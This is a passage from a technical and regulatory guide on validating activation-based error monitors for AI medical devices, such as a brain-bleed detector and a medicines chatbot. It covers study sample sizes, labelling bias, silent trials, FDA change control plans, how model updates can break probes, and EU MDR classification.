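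Related cases add less information than independent ones. If a chatbot makes several errors with the same patient, the monitor may catch all of them or none. A common correction multiplies the required number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per patient and ρ measures how similar the monitor's results are for the same patient. With five errors per patient and a ρ of 0.2, the manufacturer would need 443 errors instead of 246.

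Small labelling mistakes can also distort the monitor's measured sensitivity. Suppose experts recognise every real error but wrongly label 1% of correct outputs as errors. In 10,000 scans with 500 real errors, they would add 95 false ones. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 400 of the real errors but only about 5 of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity would be 405 / 595, or 68%. With only 100 real errors, it would fall to 43%. A second panel should therefore review every output the first panel labels as an error, which adds only a few hundred cases.

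### Enriching the sample with errors

A manufacturer can reduce the work by looking for errors where they are most likely. For example, it can compare the device's outputs with reports by radiologists who did not see the outputs, and adjudicate only the scans on which the two disagree. Suppose the device is wrong on 500 of 10,000 scans, and the reports are right on 450 of those and contain the same error on the other 50. Suppose the reports are also wrong on 50 scans that the device got right. The manufacturer would then adjudicate 500 scans and find 450 of the device's 500 errors.

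This sample omits the 50 shared errors, which may also be harder for the monitor to detect. If the monitor flags 380 of the 450 errors in the sample but only 20 of the 50 shared ones, its true sensitivity is 400 / 500, or 80%, compared with an estimate of 84% from the enriched sample. More importantly, the monitor catches only 40% of the errors that the radiologist would otherwise miss, which are the ones where an alert is most useful.

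To correct the bias, the manufacturer can also adjudicate a random 1,000 of the 9,500 scans on which the device and the report agree, and give each a weight of 9.5. It would then adjudicate 1,500 scans instead of 4,900, with a margin of roughly 6 points. But those 1,000 scans would contain only about five shared errors, so the 40% figure would remain very uncertain.

Choosing cases by the monitor's own alerts is much worse, because every error found would be one the monitor had flagged, and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

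Enrichment also inflates positive predictive value. In a test set with 246 wrong and 246 correct outputs, the same monitor would raise about 197 true alerts and 12 false ones, a positive predictive value of 94%. In routine use, that value would fall to 46% if 5% of the device's outputs were wrong, and to 14% if 1% were. The manufacturer has to recalculate the figure for the device's expected error rate before putting it in the instructions.

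### Testing patient subgroups

A monitor can have acceptable overall results and still work badly for one group. The FDA draft generally recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment. If a subgroup makes up 10% of cases and has the same error rate as the rest, a study with 246 errors will contain only about 25 from that group. An observed sensitivity of 80% would then have an interval of about 64% to 96%. If the 246 errors were instead split equally between three hospitals, the margin for each would still be about 9 points.

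Matching the precision of the overall estimate in the subgroup would require 49,200 random cases at a 5% error rate, or 246,000 at 1%. If the manufacturer selects only cases from the subgroup, it needs to adjudicate 4,900 or 24,600. Adjudicating mainly the disagreements would reduce the number further. Neither method shortens data collection. A group of hospitals that performs 10,000 scans a month would still need about five months to produce 246 errors in that subgroup at a 5% error rate, and about two years at 1%.

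Testing many subgroups also produces chance findings. Even if the monitor worked equally well in ten independent subgroups, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of their 95% confidence intervals excluded the true sensitivity. The statistical plan should therefore name the most important subgroups in advance and state what result would lead to a restriction or another study.

### Running the monitor silently

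In a silent trial, or shadow mode, software processes data from current patients, but clinicians don't see the results. This can reveal differences between archived test cases and everyday data. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers found shifts in the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format. After they corrected these problems, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two independent sets of silent data.

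A change in image format could also alter the activations that a monitor reads. If the monitor normally flags 9% of scans but flags 30% on its first day at a new hospital, the manufacturer can see the problem before experts adjudicate any cases. To detect a loss of sensitivity, the manufacturer still needs adjudicated errors.

*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers hospital software that predicts when patients will deteriorate. The silent evaluations it reports lasted 0.5 to 10 months, with an average of 4.4. In 4.4 months at a hospital that does 300 head scans a month, a device with a 5% error rate would make about 66 errors, enough to estimate the monitor's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points. At a 1% error rate, it would make about 13. A small hospital can therefore check installation and alert rates, but estimating sensitivity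 precisely requires data from several hospitals.

In a trial of a new device, clinicians don't see the device's outputs or the monitor's alerts. If the manufacturer is adding a monitor to a device already in use, clinicians see the device's outputs and may repeat its errors in their reports. Experts who adjudicate these cases should see neither the output nor the monitor's score. The FDA draft recommends similar masking for diagnostic studies.

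Published silent trials provide little guidance on validating a monitor before sale. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* included 75 of 891 articles. Most reported AUROC or similar measures, but far fewer checked outputs against the patients' actual condition. The review found no formal guidelines, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) describes the methods as not yet standardised.

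CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is developing guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the collaboration and the value of testing AI locally.

For now, a manufacturer has to write its own protocol. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* offers a starting point for US studies. Under its approach, an ethics board determines whether the software is a medical device, and researchers check for bias across subgroups and document stress tests, such as tests on images with severe metal artefacts, before the next stage.

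A silent trial can also help to configure a product. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a chest X-ray system that ran in shadow mode in Britain's National Health Service, where the findings were used to choose settings and prepare a safety case. A manufacturer that uses a trial to change a monitor's threshold has used it for development, so it needs fresh silent data to test the new threshold. The kidney researchers had such data for their corrected model.

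### Testing the device, monitor and user together

A silent trial cannot show whether alerts help patients, because nobody acts on the alerts. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge medical AI by its effect on patients' outcomes and safety. Similarly, ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to show that a risk control measure, here the monitor, reduces risk without creating unacceptable new risks.

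The FDA draft describes reader studies as the usual main evidence for imaging devices that support a clinician's decision. These studies compare how well clinicians perform with and without a device. In a study of a monitor, both groups should use the device, but only one should see the monitor's alerts. Comparing radiologists who have no software with radiologists who have both the device and the monitor would attribute the device's benefit to the monitor.

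In the example above, radiologists working without a monitor miss 50 device errors in 10,000 scans, and the monitor flags 20 of those errors. If radiologists correct all 20, the number of missed errors falls to 30, unless the absence of alerts on other scans leads them to overlook errors they would otherwise have caught.

An ordinary clinical study would need about 15,600 scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 30 errors per 10,000 scans. A reader study can use far fewer scans by including a higher proportion with device errors, but readers may then become more suspicious than in normal work. The manufacturer can reduce this effect by not telling readers how many errors to expect, and can check the result later in a small clinical trial.

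Half of the hospital groups in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* ran small clinical trials, including every group that reported lower hospital mortality. This does not prove that the trials lowered mortality, since hospitals able to run them may have been better prepared in other ways.

Validating a monitor that withholds outputs requires an additional calculation. If the monitor withholds the 875 flagged results in the 10,000-scan example, the remaining 9,125 contain only 100 errors, and the device's accuracy appears to rise from 95% to 98.9%. But 475 of the withheld results were correct. If every withheld result counts as a failure, the device gives a correct result for only 9,025 of 10,000 patients, or 90.3%. The FDA draft recommends this kind of worst-case analysis for quality filters that discard difficult images, and the same reasoning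 applies to a monitor.

The manufacturer also has to verify that the device responds correctly when the score crosses the threshold. A formula from factory inspection is useful here. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, a paper on automated inspection of high-risk devices during manufacture, give

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability),

where n is the number of tests that must all succeed. For 95% confidence in 99% reliability, n is 299. The manufacturer could therefore feed the software 299 varied inputs with scores above the threshold and check that the alert appears every time.

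The formula is unsuitable for measuring sensitivity because it allows no misses. To show a sensitivity of at least 80% with it, the monitor would have to catch 14 errors out of 14. A monitor with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% would pass only 4% of the time.

The manufacturer has to show that the monitor beats a simple check of the device's output confidence. The FDA draft recommends testing a comparator on the same cases. Suppose both methods raise the same number of alerts on a sample with 246 errors. The monitor catches 197 errors and the confidence check catches 172, and 150 of these are the same errors. The monitor's detection rate is therefore 10 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 17. If the interval included zero, the study would not justify using the more complex method.

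Testing a monitor on a generative device is harder because the same question can produce different answers and therefore different activations. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA as warning that tests developed for software with fixed outputs may not suit such devices. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes a possible alternative, loosely inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. The manufacturer would first test the device against benchmarks outside clinical care and then confirm its performance in clinical use. For a chatbot's monitor, the manufacturer could ask each benchmark question several times and treat the answers to it as related cases, not independent ones, in the statistical analysis.

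### Whether a regulator needs to know why the probe works

A manufacturer may be able to show that a probe detects errors without knowing what the probe responds to. The argument for accepting such a probe is that patients benefit from fewer uncorrected errors, however the probe works. Regulators already accept neural networks whose individual decisions nobody can fully explain, and it would be odd to require a fuller explanation of the monitor than of the device it checks.

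An explanation can also be wrong, because a direction in the activations may predict errors without causing them, as the failed attempts to correct answers by steering suggest. In its draft, the FDA warns that poorly designed explanation tools could significantly mislead users. It also asks for a description detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model, but this description covers how the monitor works and not why its score tracks errors.

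The case for requiring an explanation is that a test covers only the conditions it includes. The FDA draft gives the example of melanoma photographs that contain a ruler, which a model may learn to recognise instead of the disease. If the test photographs also contain rulers, the model will pass. A probe could similarly learn to recognise a question's format or a scanner's noise, which would help explain why some probes fail on new material. Knowing the mechanism could help a manufacturer predict such failures. In the skin study, the link between artefact colour and feature variance suggested where the Mahalanobis distance would fail and how to improve it.

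The IMDRF draft falls between the two. It suggests that more validation on a wide variety of datasets may make up for a lack of scientific evidence behind a model's features. It also says less explainable models may need more clinical evaluation to gain clinicians' trust. Neither draft requires a full causal explanation of a model.

For a narrow imaging device, strong results at new hospitals seem sufficient if the manufacturer has also tested likely shortcuts. Besides running the brightness and random-weight checks described earlier, the manufacturer could change a suspected cue, such as the text format, without changing the clinical content. A large change in the score would indicate that the monitor depends on the cue.

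The argument for requiring an explanation of how the monitor works is stronger for a chatbot, because no test can cover everything patients may type. But researchers cannot yet fully explain most probes, so this requirement would exclude monitors that might help. A regulator could instead accept a narrower claim, such as that the monitor detects wrong doses in answers about listed medicines.

### Common failures and how they show

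A developer can easily tune a monitor on the test data by accident. Suppose a developer compares 20 layers on 2,000 cases, including 100 errors, and every layer has a true AUROC of 0.75. Chance alone would spread the measured values by about 0.03 around 0.75. If the results were independent, the best layer would typically score about 0.81, but neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller. The warning signs are a drop in performance at the next hospital and a logged change to the settings after someone opened the test data.

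Artificial errors can make a test too easy. According to Zanon Diaz and colleagues, good practice in factory inspection is to use samples in which 25% to 50% of items are defective, with artificial defects if real ones are unavailable. An artificial scratch on a stent may closely resemble a real one, but if a developer changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a chatbot's answer, the probe reads activations from text that the model did not generate. The developer can detect this problem by checking whether the probe's sensitivity is much higher for artificial errors than for natural ones. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers who use synthetic data to explain how they generated it and why it is suitable.

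If the model that produces the answers also labels them, errors it cannot detect will be missing from the monitor's measured sensitivity. Suppose a chatbot makes 500 errors and labels only 350 of them as errors. If the monitor flags 315 of those 350 but only 45 of the other 150, its reported sensitivity is 90% and its true sensitivity is 72%. Experts can detect this gap by relabelling a random sample of answers without seeing the model's labels. The sample should include many answers that both the model and the monitor passed, because it will otherwise leave out errors that both missed.

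The case list can reveal other failures. Comparing patient identifiers will show whether any patient appears in both the development and test data. If the developers removed blurred scans, the final number of cases will be lower than the number collected, and the report should account for every missing case. Adjudicators who saw the device's output may agree with it more often than a masked panel does.

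### Claiming the monitor or leaving it unclaimed

A manufacturer can avoid much of this work by not relying on the monitor as a risk control measure, but only if the device meets the manufacturer's own risk criteria without it. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to claim the monitor as a risk control measure and provide the evidence. The comparison below is an inference from the general rules.

| Evidence before sale | Claimed as a risk control | Alerts shown but not claimed | Scores logged but not shown |
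|---|---|---|---|
| Device risk | May include the reduction from the monitor | Acceptable without the monitor | Acceptable without the monitor |
| Monitor accuracy | Tested against a goal set in advance, with perhaps 250 to 560 adjudicated errors | Enough to support every statement in the alert and instructions | No clinical accuracy study |
| Effect on users | Evidence that people respond and fewer errors reach patients | Evidence that alerts and their absence do not mislead people | None, because users see nothing |
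| New hazards | Delays, false alarms, misplaced trust and software faults | The same | Delays, software faults and data security |

A manufacturer that shows the monitor's alerts but makes no claims about them must still control the risks of false alarms and misplaced trust, even if the instructions call the alerts "informational". It also cannot count any benefit from the monitor.

Logging the monitor's scores without displaying them is the cheapest option. It may suit a device with a 1% error rate, where estimating the monitor's sensitivity precisely would take 24,600 random cases. The manufacturer could sell the device without the alerts and collect errors during normal use until it had enough to test the monitor. Until then, the monitor would not protect patients.

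## Getting the monitor and later changes to it through the FDA

An FDA submission describes a device and its monitor at the time of filing. Most AI models change later, and a new version of the model can make the monitor inaccurate even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer agree on some of these changes with the FDA in advance. Applying the FDA's guidance on these plans to activation monitors is an inference.

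### What the submission would cover

For the bleeding detector, the device description would identify the layer the monitor reads, the formula, the threshold, and what the device does when an alert appears or the monitor fails. The risk management file would name the hazard the monitor reduces. The performance data would include the monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate with confidence intervals. The instructions would explain what an alert means and warn that the absence of an alert does not confirm the result. If the manufacturer only logs scores, the submission would still describe the logging software and show that it cannot interfere with the detector.

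If the predicate in a 510(k) has no monitor, the monitor is a new technological characteristic, and the manufacturer has to show that it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This should be easier to show for a monitor that adds a warning than for one that withholds results, because the predicate always delivers a result and radiologists may depend on it. Before filing, the manufacturer can discuss such points with FDA staff through the Q-Submission programme.

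The FDA's most detailed advice on AI submissions, the January 2025 draft on device life cycles, was still a draft when fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed the final version on the B-list, for documents the FDA's device centre publishes if resources permit. Taylor reported on 2 October 2026 that the document had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Manufacturers can follow the 2025 draft in the meantime, but the FDA may still change it.

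### What a change control plan contains

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new 510(k) or, for a Class III device, a supplement to the original approval. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised.

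The FDA published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) as final, non-binding guidance in December 2024 and reissued it under the same title (2025) the following August. The reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to the consultancy newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the reissue, lists the same components, limits and examples as the 2024 version.

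A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to make each change, whether software or people will make it, and whether it will apply at all sites or only some. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

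The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make each change. It covers data, retraining, performance tests with preset pass limits, and the release of the update.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change separately, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of all of them. The effects of changes on each other are especially important for a device with an activation monitor, because retraining the model also affects the monitor.

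Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also generally expects the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, to stay the same. In one hypothetical example from the guidance, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms if the plan includes this, but needs a new submission to claim that the software also predicts instability. In another example, the maker of a skin lesion tool for doctors may extend it to more smartphones if they meet the plan's camera specifications, but may not offer it to patients.

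By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could use the plan to make the bleeding monitor better at detecting wrong results, but not to start presenting its alerts as signs of an unexpected tumour, because that would be a new diagnostic claim.

The manufacturer must also follow the protocol exactly. In the FDA's ventilator example, a manufacturer makes a change listed in its plan but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the protocol's, so it needs a new submission. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", which would allow the FDA to seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a submission too.

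If the manufacturer and the FDA cannot resolve problems with the plan, the agency may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

The FDA wants the device's labelling to mention the plan, and the device's public summary to describe the planned changes and tests without revealing trade secrets. A manufacturer that included refitting the monitor in its plan would therefore probably have to disclose that the device has a monitor. Future summaries may reveal more about the use of activation monitors than current ones do.

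The FDA will also consider plans for changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. A threshold that adjusts itself to keep the number of alerts constant would need such boundaries. In the example of 10,000 scans a month, the monitor raises 875 alerts at a 5% error rate. If the error rate doubled, the monitor would raise 1,250 alerts at the same threshold. A self-adjusting threshold would bring the number back to 875 and hide the increase in errors.

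### Why a model update can break the monitor

A probe's weights work only on the network that produced its training data. Suppose a company retrains a network from a new random start, and the new network computes the same two activations in the opposite order. If the next layer expects that order, the network's outputs stay the same, but an old probe that reads those activations would apply each weight to the wrong one.

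The swap does change the probe's score. In the earlier example with w = (1.5, −0.8) and b = −0.5, an answer with activations (1.2, 0.3) scored 0.74. After the swap, the same answer has activations (0.3, 1.2), and the probe computes 0.45 − 0.96 − 0.5 = −1.01, which σ turns into 0.27. The device gives the same answer, but the monitor now rates it as probably right. Retraining rarely produces an exact swap, but it can rearrange activations in less orderly ways with a similar effect.

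Feature-distance scores have the same weakness. In the two-activation example with variances of 4 and 0.25, about 5% of familiar scans score above the threshold of 6. If retraining moves the mean of the second activation by 1, the average score for familiar scans rises from 2 to 6 and about 41% of them trigger an alert, which hospitals would notice within a day.

Staff might not notice the opposite failure. If retraining halves every scan's deviation from the mean, all scores fall to a quarter of their old values. A scan that scored 16 now scores 4 and no longer triggers an alert. Alerts almost stop, and staff could easily mistake this for an improvement in the detector.

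### How far activations move between versions

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, measured how much activations differ between versions of general-purpose language models. The paper compares 23 pairs, each consisting of a base model and a version that had further training to follow instructions. The models had between 0.14 and 7 billion parameters. For each set of 50 prompts, Raju calculated the distances between all 1,225 pairs of prompts in the last layer's activations, once for each version. The drift is

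drift = 1 − ρ,

where ρ is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. If the prompts that were close together in the old version are still close together in the new one, the drift is near zero.

The average drift was 25.1%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. The average change was only 12.9% under CKA, an older measure of similarity. The gap was widest for Llama models, at 34.0% against 6.5% under CKA, so the apparent size of a change depends heavily on the measure used. Raju developed the measure that gave the higher figures and argues for its use.

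Compression had much smaller effects. In 16 models, storing the weights as 8-bit numbers caused a drift of 0.74% with a negligible loss of accuracy, and storing them as 4-bit numbers caused a drift of 3.6%. Compression keeps the activations in the same order, so a monitor is more likely to keep working after compression than after a full retraining. However, the Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to small shifts along low-variance directions, so the monitor needs retesting even after compression.

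The experiments behind these figures measured changes in activations, not how much accuracy an error probe loses when it is carried from one version to the next. Swapping two activations leaves every distance between prompts unchanged, so the drift in the example above would be zero even though the probe's score fell from 0.74 to 0.27. A large drift, on the other hand, may occur mostly in directions that the probe ignores.

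A drift measure could still serve as a quick screen. In 124 tests where small weight changes reduced a model's accuracy by less than 1%, Raju's measure raised a false alarm in 6.5% and another geometric measure did so in 38.7%. Some of these alarms might be correct for a manufacturer with a monitor, because a change that barely affects the model's accuracy could still make a probe unreliable.

The manufacturer can measure the loss by running the old monitor on the new model's activations, then refitting the monitor and running it again on the same adjudicated cases. If the old monitor's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60% and refitting restores it to 79%, the new activations still contain the signal, but the old monitor no longer fit them. If refitting restores it only to 65%, the new model's errors are harder to detect.

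This test takes much less work for scans than for free text. Experts have already labeled which test scans contain a bleed, so a program can score the new detector's outputs. A retrained chatbot writes new answers, so pharmacists would have to judge thousands of them after every update.

### A sample plan entry

The entry below is for the bleeding detector, and its limits are invented. Under it, the manufacturer changes, tests and releases the network and the monitor together.

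| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the network up to twice a year on new scans from the four scanner models in the original claim. Refit the monitor's mean, covariance and threshold. Keep the network's architecture and the monitor's layer and formula. |
| Data | Use training scans to fit the network and monitor, and separate tuning scans to set the threshold. Keep 11,200 adjudicated scans from other hospitals locked until the final test. |
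| Order of work | Freeze the network, fit the monitor, set the threshold, then run the locked test once. |
| Limits for the detector | The 95% confidence intervals must rule out a loss of more than 2 percentage points in sensitivity or specificity compared with the original version. |
| Limits for the monitor | The lower confidence limit for sensitivity must exceed 75%. The upper limit for alerts on correct results must be below 6%. |
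| Limit for the pair | The confidence interval must rule out an increase of more than 25 unflagged errors per 10,000 scans compared with the original pair. |
| Failure | Record the result and keep the current pair in use. |
| Release | Update the version number, instructions and release notes. Run stored test scans at each hospital before switching over. |
| Rollback | Restore the previous network and monitor together if fewer than 7% or more than 10.5% of all scans trigger alerts in the first month. |

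The limits resemble those in the FDA's intensive care example, where the false-alarm rate has to improve while sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, three updates could each lose 4 points of sensitivity and stay within a 5-point margin, but the total loss would be 12 points.

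Improving the detector can lower the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose the original detector makes 500 errors in 10,000 scans, and the monitor flags 400 of them. Retraining the detector fixes 200 errors, mostly obvious ones, including 180 that the monitor used to flag. The monitor now flags 220 of the remaining 300 errors, so its sensitivity falls from 80% to 73%, while the number of unflagged errors falls from 100 to 80. Patients are safer, but the update fails the 75% limit. Because a manufacturer cannot relax the limit after seeing the result, one that wants to release such an update needs to set a lower limit for the monitor in the original plan and justify it by the limit for the detector and monitor together.

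A more accurate model also leaves fewer errors for testing the monitor. At a 5% error rate, the model makes about 560 errors on the 11,200 locked scans, enough to give the monitor an 80% chance of passing. If retraining lowers the error rate to 4%, the model makes about 448 errors on the same scans, and the chance of passing falls to about 70%. The manufacturer would need 14,000 scans to bring it back to 80%.

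If the network passes and the monitor fails, the plan does not allow the manufacturer to release the better network with the monitor's alerts switched off, because that would remove a risk control measure. The FDA recommends that a plan require the manufacturer to record an unresolved failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the software that matched scans to their labels.

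If every update is tested on the same locked scans, developers learn a little from each result, even if they never see the scans. After several attempts, they may choose the version that happens to do well on those scans. The FDA asks manufacturers how they prevent this. A separate team could hold the scans, report only whether each limit was met, and replace some of the scans before each update.

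The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version. The alert rate is a practical criterion because measuring it doesn't require adjudicated cases. With 10,000 scans a month and a normal rate of 8.75%, chance moves the rate by only about half a percentage point, so the limits of 7% and 10.5% should seldom trigger a needless rollback. A hospital with 300 scans would expect 26 alerts but could easily get from 17 to 36, so limits for a single hospital have to be wider. Sensitivity could fall while the alert rate stays stable, so the manufacturer still needs adjudicated errors to check sensitivity.

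### Plan items, quality-system changes and new submissions

If a change to a 510(k) device falls outside an authorised PCCP, the manufacturer has to decide whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the device needs a new submission. If not, the manufacturer documents the change in its quality system. The test is stricter for Class III devices, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement. A PCCP is only for changes that would otherwise need a submission, so minor changes do not belong in one.

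The table applies these rules to a 510(k) device. Its answers are inferences and depend mainly on whether the manufacturer relies on the monitor as a risk control measure.

| Change | Monitor used as a risk control | Monitor that only logs scores |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting after a planned retraining | Plan item | Quality-system change |
| New threshold | Plan item if the plan gives the permitted range and test, otherwise probably a new submission | Quality-system change |
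| Different thresholds for different hospitals | Plan item if the plan states which local conditions justify them | Quality-system change |
| New layer, same formula | Plan item if the plan names the candidate layers and how to choose between them, otherwise probably a new submission | Quality-system change |
| Probe in place of a feature-distance score | Probably a new submission | Quality-system change |
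| Monitor added after clearance | Probably a new submission | Quality-system change if tests show that the device works as before |
| Alerts shown to patients instead of clinicians | New submission | Probably a new submission |
| Supplier's unannounced update | Not a plan item, and probably a new submission if the manufacturer keeps the new model | The same, because the device's own model has changed |

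Changing a monitor's threshold can matter as much as changing its network. Raising the bleeding monitor's threshold could leave dozens more errors unflagged each month. The same change to a monitor that only logs scores affects no patient directly.

A manufacturer could try to include a future monitor in the plan for a device that does not yet have one. This is difficult unless the manufacturer already knows the layer, method and pass limits, because the FDA prefers specific changes. It might be simpler to log activations first, develop the monitor on them, and then file a new 510(k) that includes the monitor and a plan for updating it.

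A supplier's unannounced update cannot follow any plan, because it reaches patients before the manufacturer has specified or tested it. If the supplier announces the update and the contract keeps the old version available for 90 days, the manufacturer can refit the monitor and complete the plan's tests before switching.

The manufacturer also needs a way to detect unannounced updates from the supplier. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough. A manufacturer with access to activations could instead run a few fixed prompts and compare the activations with stored ones. This is more sensitive than counting errors, because new weights usually alter the activations for every prompt but may change only a few answers. The comparison needs a small tolerance because different processors can round differently. If the manufacturer lacks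 access, it could compare token probabilities.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper on generative devices raises the possibility of changing the balance between evidence gathered before sale and evidence gathered after. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency expects in submissions. Innolitics noted that one trade publication called it draft guidance on the day it appeared. The paper's ideas would apply to the medicines chatbot but not to the bleeding detector, which is not generative.

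The paper's risk grid has two axes. One describes what a function does: in order, it can give general information, direct the user to a particular action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other describes the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics, the FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid. It places advice on adjusting background insulin high, even though the device only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

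It is unclear whether a monitor would change a device's position on the grid. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, reading the first axis as the probability of harm and the second as its severity. On that reading, a monitor that catches wrong outputs should lower the risk along the first axis. But if a device acts alone unless its monitor raises an alert, nobody supervises the errors the monitor misses, so the FDA could reasonably still treat the device as autonomous. Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

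The proposed premarket tests would probably include the monitor, because the FDA wants manufacturers to evaluate the device as patients will use it. One part of the tests counts false confidence as a safety failure, and another counts unnecessary refusals as failures. A monitor that withholds doubtful answers could reduce false confidence but increase unnecessary refusals, so a manufacturer should report both results with the monitor switched on.

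The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after sale. That monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. Besides asking about machine-based supervisors, the paper asks which changes could stay within the manufacturer's quality system and how manufacturers should handle updates by model suppliers. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to handle suppliers' updates. An activation monitor used as a supervisor would need refitting after such an update, but a supervisor that reads only the finished text might not.

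Innolitics, which sells related services to device makers, supports relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it earns any revenue. Monitoring continues as the device and its patients change, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

Lenz is more sceptical that the FDA will do this. Earlier FDA guidance allowed manufacturers to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after sale, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Lenz also thinks the quality-system rules may need updating, because they call for new verification when a manufacturer changes a design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any discrete change.

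The case for waiting until after launch to check a device's error rate depends on how common the errors are. Suppose a chatbot's maker claims an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is 8%. Experts would need to check about 480 answers to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 5%. If the maker waited until after launch and had 200 answers checked each month, this would take about 2.4 months. At 10,000 answers a month, patients would by then have received about 720 more wrong answers than the claimed rate implied. Checking 480 answers before sale would be little work compared with the harm it could avoid.

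Rare errors are a reason to use a monitor. If one answer in 2,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a study of 480 answers has a 79% chance of finding none, yet a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a month would make about 50 such mistakes. Reviewers who picked answers at random would read 2,000 on average to find each one. With a monitor that had 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity for these mistakes, they would read about 126 flagged answers for each one. This would help only if the manufacturer could show that the monitor works on mistakes too rare to appear in most premarket tests.

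Commenters on the paper disagree about the best approach, according to RAPS. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, objects to treating patient-facing functions as riskier by default. The law may also change, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported in late October that a senator had released draft legislation to give the FDA new authority over AI. A manufacturer filing now still has to meet the existing standard for its route to market and cannot count on a monitoring plan to make up for missing evidence.

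## Meeting the EU Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act

A manufacturer that sells a monitored device in the European Union must comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The MDR applies now, and the AI Act's main duties for medical devices start on 2 August 2028. How either law applies to an activation monitor has to be inferred.

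### The class of the device and its monitor

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the EU MDR classifies software by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and to Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration.

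The wording of Rule 11 points to Class III for the bleeding detector because a missed bleed can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities agree on common interpretations, is less strict in its non-binding software guidance, MDCG 2019-11. The guidance reserves Class III for software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition, and puts software that only guides the next steps in Class IIb. A manufacturer could therefore argue for Class IIb if a radiologist reads every scan. RegDesk's *Regulatory Updates*, a software vendor's blog, advises manufacturers to record a traceable reason for the class they choose. An automated insulin controller falls in Class III under Rule 22, which covers closed-loop treatment.

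A monitor inside the device shares the device's class. Under Annex VIII, software that influences the use of another device also takes that device's class, so a company that sold a separate monitor for a Class III detector would probably need Class III certification, even if the monitor only displayed a warning.

The class also determines how much technical documentation the notified body assesses. It assesses the documentation of every Class III device, but only representative samples for most Class IIa and IIb devices. A company with several similar Class IIb imaging products could therefore start selling one whose monitor no outside reviewer has examined.

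### Safety requirements and clinical evaluation

Section 17.1 of the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the EU MDR requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform as intended. For the bleeding monitor, this means the same scan should get the same alert every time. If the alert threshold is 6, rounding could change the alert by giving a scan a score of 5.9998 on one processor and 6.0003 on another. To check for this, the manufacturer could run 1,000 stored scans on every supported processor and count the scans whose alerts differ.

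Repeatability is harder to achieve with a chatbot because its answers to the same question can vary and so get different scores. A probe that reads only the prompt avoids this problem, but it may miss errors that become detectable only as the model writes its answer.

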